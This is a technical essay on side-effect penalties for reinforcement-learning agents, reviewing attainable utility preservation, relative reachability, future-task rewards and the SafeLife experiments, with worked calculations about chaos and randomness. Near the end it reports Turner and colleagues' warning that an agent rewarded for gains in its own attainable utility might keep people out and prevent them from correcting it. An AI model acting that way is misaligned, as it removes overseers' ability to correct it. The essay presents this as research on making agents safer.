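Turner and colleagues reasoned that if the attainable utilities of different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "avoid side effects". In 2020, they reported that five were enough in the Options room. They inferred that attainable utilities for different goals are correlated.

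The correlation comes from how many arrangements of itself and the crate the agent can still reach. The crate room has eleven free squares. At the start, the agent can reach 60 arrangements. If it pushes the crate to the right, it can reach 47 of them. If it pushes the crate into the corner, it can reach only 10, one for each square where it can stand.

As with the painted vase, a farsighted agent's attainable utility depends only on the best arrangement it can reach. If it can reach n arrangements, the best one's reward averages n/(n + 1). If we ignore travel time and treat the goal as an ordinary square, pushing the crate right lowers attainable utility by about 0.5%, and pushing it into the corner lowers it by 7.6%. With λ = 0.67, the penalties are 0.003 and 0.051. The corner route saves two steps, but they are worth 0.008, less than the extra penalty, so the agent should push the crate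 right. Any λ between about 0.11 and 1 gives the same choice. Turner and colleagues also found that the agent caused damage again when λ was small, and suggested that designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job.

The corner push puts 50 of the 60 arrangements out of reach, so five in six random goals lose their best arrangement. The chance that five goals all keep theirs is 1 in 7,776. The goals don't have to be about crates for this to happen. Their rewards are independent, but they all depend on the same set of reachable arrangements, so when that set shrinks, most attainable utilities fall together.

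A later experiment tests this explanation. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, trained an AUP agent with 20 random goals in Options and Damage. They then drew 1,000 new random goals and scored the agent on each by adding the reward it collected in its first ten steps to the most it could get afterwards. In Options, the AUP agent beat an agent without a penalty on 78% of the new goals, by 15.6 on average. This is close to what counting arrangements predicts. The AUP agent can choose among 47 arrangements and the other agent among 10 others, so the AUP agent should have access to the best one for 82% of goals, with an average lead of about 17.

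In Damage, the AUP agent won on only 49% of the new goals, and the median difference was almost zero. Turner and colleagues were unsure why. One possible reason is that the person moves. No agent can keep the room in a fixed arrangement while someone is pacing in it, so many random goals are easier to achieve with the person gone, and an agent that spared the person can still bump into them later. The AUP agent did avoid the person during its original task. But a goal drawn at random is about as likely to favour removing the person as keeping them, so success in Damage shouldn't be taken as a sign that random goals include concern for people.

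### A room without weather

These goals depended on every detail of the state, which was Krakovna's worry about random goals, but the rooms contained very little detail. Turner and colleagues later described them as having dozens of states, deterministic dynamics and immediate side effects. The person, the belt and the pallet do move without the agent, but on a fixed schedule that doesn't change if the agent steps left. Nothing in the rooms turns a small difference into a large one, so the experiments contained no butterfly effect for AUP to ignore or penalize.

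The planner could also foresee everything and steer the room into most of the arrangements that a goal might reward, advantages that no robot has outdoors. In the earlier calculations, an agent with both abilities incurred the smallest butterfly penalty, and a loss of its ability to steer was easiest to detect.

The figure of five goals depends on the room being small. In the earlier example of a vase whose shards the robot could arrange in 1,000 ways, breaking the vase closed off two of 1,002 states. One random goal in 501 would have its best state among those two. A set of five random goals would include such a goal about 1% of the time, and a designer would need about 350 goals for an even chance of including one.

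Details that the agent can't control cause a different problem. Suppose the agent can see through a window in the crate room whether it is raining in each of ten towns, and a fresh coin toss decides each town's weather at every step. Each random goal now assigns 1,024 rewards to every arrangement of the agent and the crate, one for each combination of weather across the towns. The agent can't foresee the rain, so it can only pick the arrangement with the highest average reward, and all the averages are close to 1/2.

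| Towns visible through the window | Fall in attainable utility from the corner push | Penalty at λ = 0.67 | Gain from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 0.051 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.0003 | 0.008 |

With ten towns, the penalty barely outweighs the benefit of the shortcut, and with twenty it no longer stops the agent from doing damage by pushing the crate into the corner. The agent isn't paralysed, because the rain adds nothing to the true penalty for walking about. The agent would also have trouble learning the goals' attainable utilities. Training lasted at most 120,000 steps, enough for an average of 2,000 visits to each of the 60 arrangements. With ten towns, the same training would average about two visits to each of 61,440 states.

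Krakovna and colleagues observed a similar problem to the butterfly effect on a small scale. In their crate room, an agent that pushes the crate right can push it back, but the agent ends up on the other side of the crate. The exact starting state therefore can't be restored whichever way the crate goes. A penalty for making that state unreachable was at its maximum for both routes, and the agent pushed the crate into the corner. In another room, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, and an agent penalized for that behaved much like one with no penalty.

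Attainable utility and relative reachability both avoided the problem in the crate room because they measure how much the agent has lost, which is an advantage over measuring only whether it can return to exactly the same state. But the irrelevant difference was only which side of a crate the agent stood on, and the relevant difference was still a large part of everything in the room.

### The cost of moving

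When Turner and colleagues lowered γ, the model-free agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving, because its auxiliary Q-values became sensitive to its immediate surroundings. This finding bears more directly on irrelevant differences. The best γ for Options was about 0.996. With γ closer to 1, the agent performed worse because it needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

A step brings the agent closer to some high-reward squares and takes it further from others. If it can step straight back, the guarantee about reversible moves limits the change in any goal's attainable utility to 1. That limit is 10% of the maximum when γ = 0.9, but only 0.4% when γ = 0.996. At λ = 0.67, the total penalty for a seven-step walk to the goal could therefore be nearly 0.5 when γ = 0.9, but only about 0.02 when γ = 0.996.

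The calculations for chaotic worlds also predicted that nearsighted agents would receive larger penalties for irrelevant differences over the range of γ that designers normally use. The pattern reverses for extremely nearsighted agents. In the discussion of a later paper by Turner and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that the penalty vanishes at γ = 0 if the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, because the agent then counts only the current state's reward, which is the same whatever it does. The formula for a machine that foresees the weather but can't steer it shows the same reversal once it includes the current step. The ratio is zero at γ = 0, highest at about 0.62, and lower again as γ approaches 1.

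The penalty in the gridworld shrinks as γ rises, as predicted, but at a different rate and for a different reason. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.996, the maximum relative penalty for a reversible step falls by a factor of about 25, while the predicted butterfly penalty falls only by a factor of about 5, from 15% to 2.9%. The gridworld agent can always walk back, and a step's delay hardly matters to a farsighted agent. An agent that has changed the weather can't restore it, so it has to wait for good and bad luck to average out. Raising γ greatly reduced the penalty for movement in these rooms, but it would be a much weaker remedy for an agent that foresaw the weather.

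## Experiments in a world with randomness and chaos

In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved tests of AUP from small rooms to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow, collide and die out, sometimes at random. Only one of their four tasks had random disturbances. In that task, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty, while an agent penalized for changes to the board usually earned nothing. These results support Turner's answer to the butterfly-effect objection less directly than they seem to, because the two penalties differed in several ways at once and the auxiliary goals ignored most of the detail on the board.

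### The SafeLife board

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a game as a benchmark for safe behaviour. The game follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid holds a live or dead cell and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three. An undisturbed square block of four live cells never changes, because each has three live neighbours. Adding a live cell beside the block gives two of the four a fourth live neighbour, so they die at the next step, and the change may spread from there.

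The agent walks around the board and can create or destroy a live cell next to it, or do nothing. The eight cells around it stay frozen, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by coming near. "Append" tasks reward the agent for putting live cells on marked squares, and "prune" tasks reward it for removing red cells. Green cells bring no reward. Their patterns are fragile, and damage to them counts as the side effect.

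The randomness comes from spawners, cells that create live yellow neighbours at random. If the agent walks through the yellow patterns, new random ones soon replace them. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted to see whether an agent could protect the green patterns while ignoring the yellow ones. They expected penalties based on reachability to work poorly with spawners, because nearly every state the agent visits is unique.

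The yellow cells are therefore something like the weather, and the green ones like the vase. A disturbance can spread at most one square per step in each direction, so on the 26-by-26 benchmark boards it could reach 441 of the 676 squares after ten steps and the whole board after thirteen.

Unlike in the weather, chaos in a level without spawners is mostly how the damage happens. The agent knocks a green pattern, and the pattern falls apart over many steps. Such a level tests whether a penalty covers delayed harm. Only a level with spawners contains much chaos that a good penalty ought to ignore.

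### How the side-effect score handles randomness

The butterfly-effect objection also applies to scoring an agent on such a board, because the score compares a future that contains the agent's actions with one that doesn't. Wainwright and Eckersley dealt with this by averaging before comparing, as Armstrong had recommended in 2012.

When an episode ends, their program runs the board for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds each type of cell. It does the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. It then calculates the least work needed to turn one map of averages into the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as 0.20 units of work, moving it by five counts as 0.76, and the amount approaches 1 for long distances. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

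Suppose a square in a yellow region is alive 30% of the time. Its state differs between two unrelated snapshots 42% of the time, but the fraction of snapshots in which it is alive typically differs by only about 0.016 between two sets of 1,000 independent snapshots. Successive boards in a real run aren't independent, so the difference is larger in practice. Wainwright and Eckersley found that two runs without any interference differed by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of boards, so they would need 4,000 boards to halve it. Partnership on AI warns on its *SafeLife* page, which describes a later version of the benchmark, that even a perfect agent may appear to disrupt up to about 3% of existing patterns in levels with spawners.

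The method takes all 1,000 boards from a single run. This works if, over a long run, the random regions pass through the same mixture of patterns whatever happened at the start. Small boards with spawners come close to this. Weather may too, but it can have lasting consequences. If a storm changes which children are born, the two averages will still differ after another thousand days.

Turner and colleagues followed this scoring method and counted only green cells. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score, while differences among yellow cells add nothing unless yellow growth reaches the green patterns. The scorers had decided in advance which differences matter, which is reasonable for a test because the agents never saw the score. But a low score shows only that an agent spared the green cells, not whether it ignored harmless chaos.

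### Five agents and a one-number goal

Turner and colleagues compared five agents:

- PPO had no penalty. Its name stands for proximal policy optimization, a common training method that improves an agent's behaviour in small steps.
- DQN (deep Q-network) also had no penalty, but learned Q-values with a neural network.
- The state-difference agent, which they called "Naive", used PPO and lost reward according to roughly how many cells differed from the starting board.
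- The AUP agent used PPO and an AUP penalty with one auxiliary goal, produced by an image encoder.
- The random-projection agent was the same except that its auxiliary goal was a random weighted sum of the pixels.

The earlier gridworld experiments used goals that gave every state its own random reward. An agent could not have learned the Q-values of such goals in SafeLife, where it would hardly ever see the same board twice, so the SafeLife experiments needed a goal that a neural network could learn.

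The AUP agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps and stored the images it observed. Turner and colleagues used these images to train an autoencoder, made up of an encoder, which here compressed each image into a single number, and a decoder, which was trained to reconstruct the image from that number. The encoder's number then became the auxiliary reward, without anyone choosing what it should represent. Over the next million steps, another network learned the Q-values for this reward, and for the last 3.9 million steps the agent learned its actual task under the penalty.

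Turner and colleagues averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals but, unlike in the gridworlds, did not divide it by SCALE, so the right λ depends on the units of the auxiliary reward. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces the full penalty before it has learned its task may learn to do nothing.

For each task they generated four sets of levels, mostly with eight levels and five training runs per set. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

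### Results by task

The table compares the AUP agent with PPO, and the other two penalized agents with whichever agent they most resembled.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | State-difference agent | Random-projection agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | above PPO's | 28% of PPO's | less reward than AUP, few side effects | reward like the state-difference agent's, side effects like DQN's |
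| prune-still-easy | about equal to PPO's | about 75% of PPO's | less reward than AUP, far fewer side effects | like PPO on both |
| append-still | below PPO's | 63% of PPO's | less reward than AUP, fewer side effects | slightly worse than AUP on both |
| append-spawn | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | usually no reward | reward like AUP's, 52% of PPO's side effects |

Only append-spawn has spawners. In the other three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so the distance from the starting board is a good guide to the damage. The state-difference agent caused less damage than AUP in two of them, though it always earned less reward. Turner and colleagues thought it earned less because it was penalized even for moving a crate that it could easily have moved back.

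The random-projection agent's result in append-spawn is a little uncertain because Turner and colleagues give conflicting reports of it. They first write that the agent did extremely poorly, then that it matched AUP's reward and had 48% fewer side effects than PPO. Their discussion repeats the more favorable report.

A penalty cannot raise the highest reward an agent could earn, so AUP's extra reward must come from a change in how the agent learns. Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty might guide the agent and so speed up training, which would be odd because the penalty is based on a goal unrelated to the task. In append-spawn, AUP's episodes were a third shorter than PPO's, so it had less time to cause side effects. If side effects grew in proportion to time, shorter episodes would have cut them to 67% of PPO's level, but they fell to 39%. In append-still, AUP had fewer side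 effects even though its episodes lasted about 780 steps, against 472 for PPO. Shorter episodes therefore explain at most part of the reduction in side effects.

Another part of AUP's benefit might come from a penalty for acting at all. Errors in the learned Q-values penalize every action except the no-op, and an agent that acts less often does less damage. Comparing AUP with an agent that is penalized by a small fixed amount whenever it acts would have shown how much of the benefit came from the auxiliary goal.

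### Natural change or butterfly effects?

In append-spawn, the state-difference agent's penalty compared the board with the *starting* board, so the agent lost reward for everything the spawners did, even if its own actions had no influence on them. Its failure there therefore doesn't demonstrate the butterfly effect, although it can easily seem to.

Suppose the spawners keep switching 50 cells on and off, each alive 30% of the time, and all 50 are empty at the start. In Wainwright and Eckersley's version of the penalty, with a weight of 1, the agent loses a point whenever a cell leaves its starting state and regains it if the cell returns. Within a few steps, the agent loses about 15 points even if it does nothing, which is as much as it earns for creating five new cells. After that, its total fluctuates by about 3 points, as much as the reward for one new cell.

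Wainwright and Eckersley had seen this happen a year earlier. In levels with spawners, the penalty discouraged their agents from starting new episodes and outweighed the reward for the task. It also encouraged them to destroy the spawners, so the penalized agents did more harm to the yellow regions than the unpenalized ones. The penalty that Turner and colleagues compared with AUP was therefore already known to fail in such levels, and the reason for its failure has little to do with chaos.

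AUP failed with the same baseline in the Interference room, so it might have failed here too. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this baseline gives an agent a reason to stop irreversible changes that would have happened anyway. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of DeepMind's work on such penalties, reports this interference for both relative reachability and attainable utility in the sushi restaurant.

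The fair comparison for AUP would be with a state-difference penalty that uses the stepwise baseline. If the spawners' random draws were the same in both cases, the board one step after acting would differ from the board one step after doing nothing only in the few squares around the agent. The agent would not be penalized for natural change and might have done well in append-spawn. The butterfly effect would appear only if the penalty compared boards further in the future. After thirteen steps of simulated inaction, the agent's smallest movement could have changed yellow cells anywhere on a benchmark board.

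AUP used a discount factor (γ) of 0.97, so a reward thirteen steps away still counted for 67% of its full value. This is a point in AUP's favour, since a penalty with a very short horizon could be unaffected by chaos without measuring attainable utility at all.

A crude penalty does not always fail on a changing board. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) tested an agent that subtracted SafeLife's built-in impact penalty from its reward. In a prune task with patterns that changed by themselves, the agent caused very few side effects because it did very little, and it failed the task. In the corresponding append task, it performed about as well as some versions of their own method. They tested the agents on 100 levels not used in training.

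### What the goals left out

The encoder's goal is much coarser than the fine-grained random goals that worried Krakovna. Turner and colleagues shrank each image by averaging neighbouring pixels and reduced its colours to brightness before the encoder compressed the whole board into one number. Fifty yellow squares alone have about 10¹⁵ arrangements, so a single number learned from 100,000 blurry images cannot usefully distinguish them.

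The goal therefore came closer to giving the same reward to all the microstates people regard as equivalent, which is the condition under which chaos causes no problem. We don't know how close it came, because Turner and colleagues did not establish what the number represented. If it tracked the overall brightness of the board, for instance, yellow cells would have affected it.

The network that learned the Q-values also could not predict the spawners' random draws. It could only learn averages over them, and averaging removes most of the remaining effect of chaos. So the experiment used both a goal with little detail and an agent with little foresight, and either alone might have been enough to limit the effect of chaos.

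The random projection is a better test of detailed goals. It gives each pixel of the shrunken image a random weight between 0 and 1, without an encoder to select what to keep, much like the linear goals Turner suggested in 2018. The agent using this projection still halved the side effects in append-spawn, which suggests that AUP can tolerate a fair amount of irrelevant detail.

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 0.5 per step for each live cell, and the agent destroys four green cells that it never repairs. With γ = 0.97, the goal's discounted return falls by about 67. If the agent instead disturbs four yellow cells, and new ones replace them after five steps, the return falls by about 9. The goal doesn't depend on colour, but lasting damage reduces its return about seven times as much as damage that the spawners soon undo. Any random goal that rewards brightness would give the same protection,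 provided that the harmless patterns regenerate and the valuable ones don't, which is how SafeLife is designed.

But the random-projection agent did little in the static tasks, where there was less noise. Its penalty weight may be the reason. Turner and colleagues list its λ as 0.001, compared with a final value of 0.1 for the encoder goal. Since neither penalty was divided by SCALE, and a sum over many pixels may be much larger than the encoder's single number, we can't tell from these figures which agent had the stronger penalty. Neither goal tests the hardest case, in which every arrangement of yellow cells has an unrelated reward.

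Turner and colleagues also varied the amount of detail directly, using encoders with 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers and making each goal a random weighted sum of those numbers. More numbers usually meant more side effects. This fits the worry about fine-grained goals, but agents also had more trouble learning the Q-values of the more detailed goals, and a reviewer pointed out that the two explanations could not be separated. However, when every episode took place on a new level, an encoder with 16 numbers seemed to reduce side effects considerably without reducing the reward. All of these tests used append-still-easy, which has no spawners, so they can't show how detail interacts with randomness.

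### Puzzles about goals, weights and levels

In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects, and the agent needed about five in the Options room. In SafeLife, one goal worked well, and sets of four or eight did worse. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who guessed that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for a wide range of goals. That would explain why one goal is enough, but not why eight are worse.

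The way they generated the goals may be part of the explanation. In this comparison, they kept the encoder's output to a single number, so by their description every auxiliary goal was that number or at most a rescaled copy of it. Unless they trained a new encoder for each goal, which they don't mention, using eight goals meant training eight separate networks to estimate essentially the same thing. The comparison would then show the effect of extra estimates, not of a more varied auxiliary set.

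A student project gives weak evidence that a variety of auxiliary goals helps. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, Saxena and Crowley trained agents to cross SafeLife levels and took each auxiliary reward from a neural network with random, fixed weights. The best (lowest) side-effect score each agent reached was 5.2 without a penalty, 2.9 with one auxiliary goal, and 2.0 with four or eight. These scores are not averages, and they compare the final green cells with the initial ones instead of with an undisturbed future. They also tried an agent that learned the penalty directly, without separate Q-values for the auxiliary goals, but most of its episodes ran out of time before it reached the exit.

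Raising the final penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the AUP agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. Another reviewer noticed that, in the submitted version, a stronger penalty sometimes went with *more* side effects, and asked for an explanation. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, so the success in append-spawn did not depend on a λ chosen for that task. This makes the result more convincing, but it also means nobody measured how wide a range of weights works when spawners are present.

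The results also depended on the levels. In append-still-easy, AUP had 28% of PPO's side effects in the main experiment. In the experiment that varied the settings, AUP with the same default settings had just over half of PPO's side effects on other randomly generated levels. In a post about the study, Turner and colleagues reported large differences between sets of levels and listed as an open question how often the choice of levels makes AUP do badly. They couldn't explain why AUP did so much better in append-spawn than in prune-still-easy, which looks like an easier task. One reviewer noted that the results of different agents overlapped heavily, and another saw the paper as a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation. Because each task had only four sets of levels, the 39% figure is best read only as a sign that AUP's side effects were well below PPO's.

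Training on the same few levels probably helped too. Side effects tended to rise as the number of levels grew, though AUP always caused fewer than PPO.

The append-spawn result is harder to interpret because each agent first practised the task for 2 million steps on append-still-easy levels, which have no spawners, before moving to the random ones. Turner and colleagues had already trained the AUP agent's encoder and auxiliary Q-values on both kinds of level, but the agent first learned to act under the penalty on levels without spawners. It may have learned to avoid green patterns there and kept doing so on the random levels. PPO also practised without spawners first, so this doesn't explain away the difference between the two agents. But the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could learn to be careful from the penalty if it learned the task among random patterns from the start.

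### Separating chaos from everything else

The later experiments on SafeLife by Miret and colleagues did not include AUP, and those by Saxena and Crowley did not isolate the effect of randomness. When Turner and colleagues tested AUP again in 2022, they went back to small deterministic rooms.

A test of the butterfly-effect objection would need to hold fixed most of what varied in 2020. Both penalties should use the stepwise baseline and look equally far ahead, and the agents should train on random levels from the beginning. It would also help to hold the environment's randomness fixed. *Look Back* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper that isn't about side effects, explains that such randomness can hide the effect of an action even if the agent has an accurate model. In SafeLife, an experimenter could give the spawners the same random draws in both futures. Any remaining difference would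 come from the agent's action, including whatever the Game of Life rules had amplified.

The experimenter could then put the agent beside a yellow region, far from anything green, and measure the penalty for disturbing that region as it grows. A state-difference penalty computed many steps ahead should grow with the region. The AUP penalty should stay near zero for coarse goals, apart from errors in the Q-values.

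The most informative version would give each exact board its own random reward and vary what the agent can foresee. If the agent cannot predict the spawners, the true penalty should still be close to zero. If it knows every future draw but can't steer the patterns, the earlier formula puts the penalty for each harmless action at about 8% of SCALE when γ = 0.97. Because no agent could learn such goals by trial and error, the experimenter would have to calculate their values by simulation. If the spawners' draws are known and the agent does nothing after its first move, this takes one run of the board for each choice.

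## Proposals to choose or learn the auxiliary goals

The encoder in SafeLife removed most of the irrelevant detail from the auxiliary goal, but it was trained without regard to what people care about. In the 2019 discussion of impact penalties, Krakovna suggested an auxiliary set that rewards a broad sample of things people value and leaves the rest to generalization. The set would not include the position of an air molecule, so the weather could change the penalty only by affecting something in the set.

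A random sample of goals detects widespread harm much more reliably than isolated harm. Suppose people care about 1,000 things and a designer picks 50 of them at random as goals. An action that damages 100 of the 1,000 has less than a 0.5% chance of affecting none of the chosen goals. That chance rises to 60% for an action that damages ten things and 95% for one that ruins a single thing. Real goals overlap more than this, since hosting dinners requires chairs, plates and a dry floor, and Krakovna's generalization would have to come from that overlap.

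In 2021, Krakovna suggested to Filan that designers could build auxiliary goals from features a robot's neural network had learned, instead of listing the goals by hand. A household robot that learns to carry out people's tasks would have to learn to recognize the objects in those tasks, and a goal could then use a learned feature such as whether a vase is green or red. Krakovna had not tried this and didn't know how practical it would be.

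### Goals from possible later tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. Breaking a vase, for example, matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it.

Their agent has a current task and one unknown later task, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular state. If the agent needs N steps to get there, the later task is worth γᴺ. During the current task, the agent earns an extra reward proportional to

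Σᵢ F(i) × (the average of γ^Nᵢ)

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. In the experiments, F gives every possible goal state the same probability.

This reward alone would make the agent interfere with other people. When a customer eats a dish of sushi, every later task involving that sushi becomes impossible, so the agent gains by taking the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same later task. The real agent collects the reward only when both have reached the goal, so N becomes the larger of their two step counts. Saving the sushi then earns no extra reward, because the reference agent let the customer eat it. They prove that in a deterministic world, doing nothing earns at least as much of the extra reward as any other behaviour.

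They tested this in the sushi restaurant, where the belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the values of the later tasks, the agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 with it. The network version was less reliable at preventing side effects. In a puzzle with three boxes, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. The exact method ran out of memory on this puzzle, even though it contained nothing like weather.

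The belt runs on a fixed schedule, so the restaurant tests natural change but not random events. Krakovna and colleagues say their proof does not cover random events, and give the example of a person who walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to interfere with the person in those cases and not to break the vase in the others. They suggest giving both agents the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its random events, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

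Chaos adds another difficulty. Suppose the only later task requires an intact vase and is worth 1, ignoring travel time. A harmless step by the agent changes the timing of everything that follows, so whether the person comes in is drawn again, with a 10% chance that they do. The table compares the future-task reward with an AUP penalty that is computed by simulating inaction until after the possible visit and is not divided by SCALE.

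| What the agent does | Future-task reward, separate random draws | Future-task reward, same seed | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Takes a harmless step | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Keeps everyone out | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

With separate draws, both vases survive 81% of the time if the agent does nothing. Keeping everyone out raises this to 90%, so the agent has a reason to interfere. The shared seed removes that reason for an agent that stands still. But once the agent has taken a step, the two futures no longer match, and it again gains 0.09 by keeping everyone out. The shared seed also brings back the butterfly effect, because the agent loses 0.09 by taking the harmless step.

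AUP does better in this example because it averages before subtracting and penalizes gains as well as losses. But comparing averages can still miss damage the agent causes. If the agent keeps everyone out and then takes a shortcut that breaks the vase 10% of the time, the vase's chance of survival stays at 90%. A penalty that compared only the final averages would be zero, even though the agent would have caused every breakage.

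The future-task method doesn't by itself remove irrelevant detail either. If every exact state is equally likely to be the next goal, each task in the thousand-bit world requires one particular pattern of rain across 1,000 towns. In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which was useful in the thousand-bit world only after someone had grouped the states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning F from human feedback instead, which would bring in knowledge of human values.

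Turner and colleagues gave side-effect penalties a similar foundation in 2022. In their model, the designers start the agent with uncertain information about what they want and have a probability p, at each step, of revealing the true objective. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

(1 − p) × (the expected reward now) + p × (the expected attainable utility)

Both expectations use the designers' probabilities for what the true objective might be, and the discount factor becomes (1 − p)γ. The future-task method is approximately the special case in which every exact state is equally likely to be the objective. The model also suggests a weight of p/(1 − p) for attainable utility relative to the task. If the designers expect to reveal the objective after about ten steps, p is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11.

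On this account, auxiliary goals are guesses about what people may ask for later. Nobody will ask for one exact arrangement of air molecules, so such goals deserve almost no weight, and independent random rewards for microstates are poor guesses. However, the designers have to supply the probability that people will ask for each goal.

The model allows random transitions, and one version of the formula compares the agent's attainable utility with the average over the states that inaction might have produced. The agent's actions don't change that average, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The agent is rewarded for gains in its own attainable utility, and in the vase example it would keep everyone out. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent might also prevent people from correcting it.

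### The values of other people

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. Choosing the auxiliary goal well doesn't fix this, as in the earlier case of the ruined farms and the agent with its own greenhouses.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's attainable utilities with the prospects of others. Their agent has a set of possible value functions V, each giving the future reward that somebody else can expect from a state, and a probability P(V) for each. When the agent finishes in state s′, its final reward is

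α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. The value functions can belong to people whose abilities differ from the agent's, and those people need not act optimally. If the sum included farmers' value functions, the ruined farms would count against the agent whether or not it had greenhouses.

Each V is an expected reward, so weather that nobody can foresee does not affect it, as in AUP. If the agent knows that a harmless step will move a hailstorm from one farm to a similar one, the loss and the gain cancel in the sum, whereas AUP would penalize both changes. But the same cancellation would let the agent make up for ruining one farm by enriching another. A variant that counts only losses relative to the starting state prevents this cancellation and therefore penalizes the moved hailstorm.

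In one experiment, two agents must each build a box in a factory that opens with a single key. The first agent chooses its behaviour, while the second follows a fixed script.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent puts almost no weight on the second, it leaves with the key. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and gains the second agent 90, so the first agent returns it at any weight above 1/90. At a weight above 1, the first agent also waits for the second to build its box before building its own. A large weight can harm third parties. In another example, an agent that cared a great deal about one neighbour's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer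 route.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list climate and waterways among the things an agent should consider, but their experiments include neither. They also leave open how to obtain realistic value functions and how to compare rewards between people who measure them on different scales. Designers need to know more about human values for this approach than for a list of goals, because they have to know how well off each person would be, not only which things matter.

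Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested what random goals could achieve without information about others. They used small rooms based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. One term in the agent's reward uses imagined random goals to discourage side effects. The other evaluates a trapped person's situation as if the agent were in that position. The agent can learn during training what it is like to be stuck in a vat.

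In a room with an empty vat on the shortest route, the side-effect term alone kept 99.5% of vats intact, against 3.8% without it. When the vat held a person, the same term kept 99.7% intact, and the agent rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes. Adding the second term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. With random goals, the agent learned to leave things alone, even when a person needed help. The second term corrected this, but it relies on the assumption that what is bad for the agent is also bad for the person. That holds for being trapped in a vat but would fail for many human concerns.

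### Preferences inferred from the state of a room

The condition of a room where people have been living is evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this evidence in place of a list of goals. In the paper, a robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been moving about for some time. The robot considers how she might have acted and what she might have wanted, then works out which preferences make the room's present state most likely. It adds those preferences to its task reward.

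Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have had a 50% chance of breaking it on each crossing. The vase would have survived only 3% of the time if she didn't care about it, and almost always if she did, so an intact vase is strong evidence that she cares. Rain outside is equally likely whatever she prefers, so it gives the robot no reason to care about rain. The robot ignores irrelevant details here because people had no control over them, so nobody has to label them irrelevant.

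In one test, a toy train ran along a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. The robot that learned from the initial state put no weight on the train's position and a negative weight on broken trains, and it walked around the train. A robot penalized for changes from the starting features immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. Relative reachability also passed this test, since no later action could repair a broken train. Shah and colleagues did not test AUP.

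| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Learning from the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Moving toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Collecting apples without a task reward | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Supplying the train with batteries without a reward for it | fail | fail | fail | pass |
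| Vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

In the battery test, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. The learning robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was gone and the train was still running. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether designers should want a robot to make such inferences, because it might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it had been given.

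The train follows a fixed track, so this experiment doesn't test chance either, but the mathematics allows for it. When Alice acts, she doesn't know which of several outcomes will follow. If she went out and it happened to rain, an algorithm that treated the actual outcome as her aim might infer that she wanted rain. Shah and colleagues derive a correction that reduces the credit for the outcome that occurred and increases it for the outcomes that might have occurred, in proportion to their probabilities.

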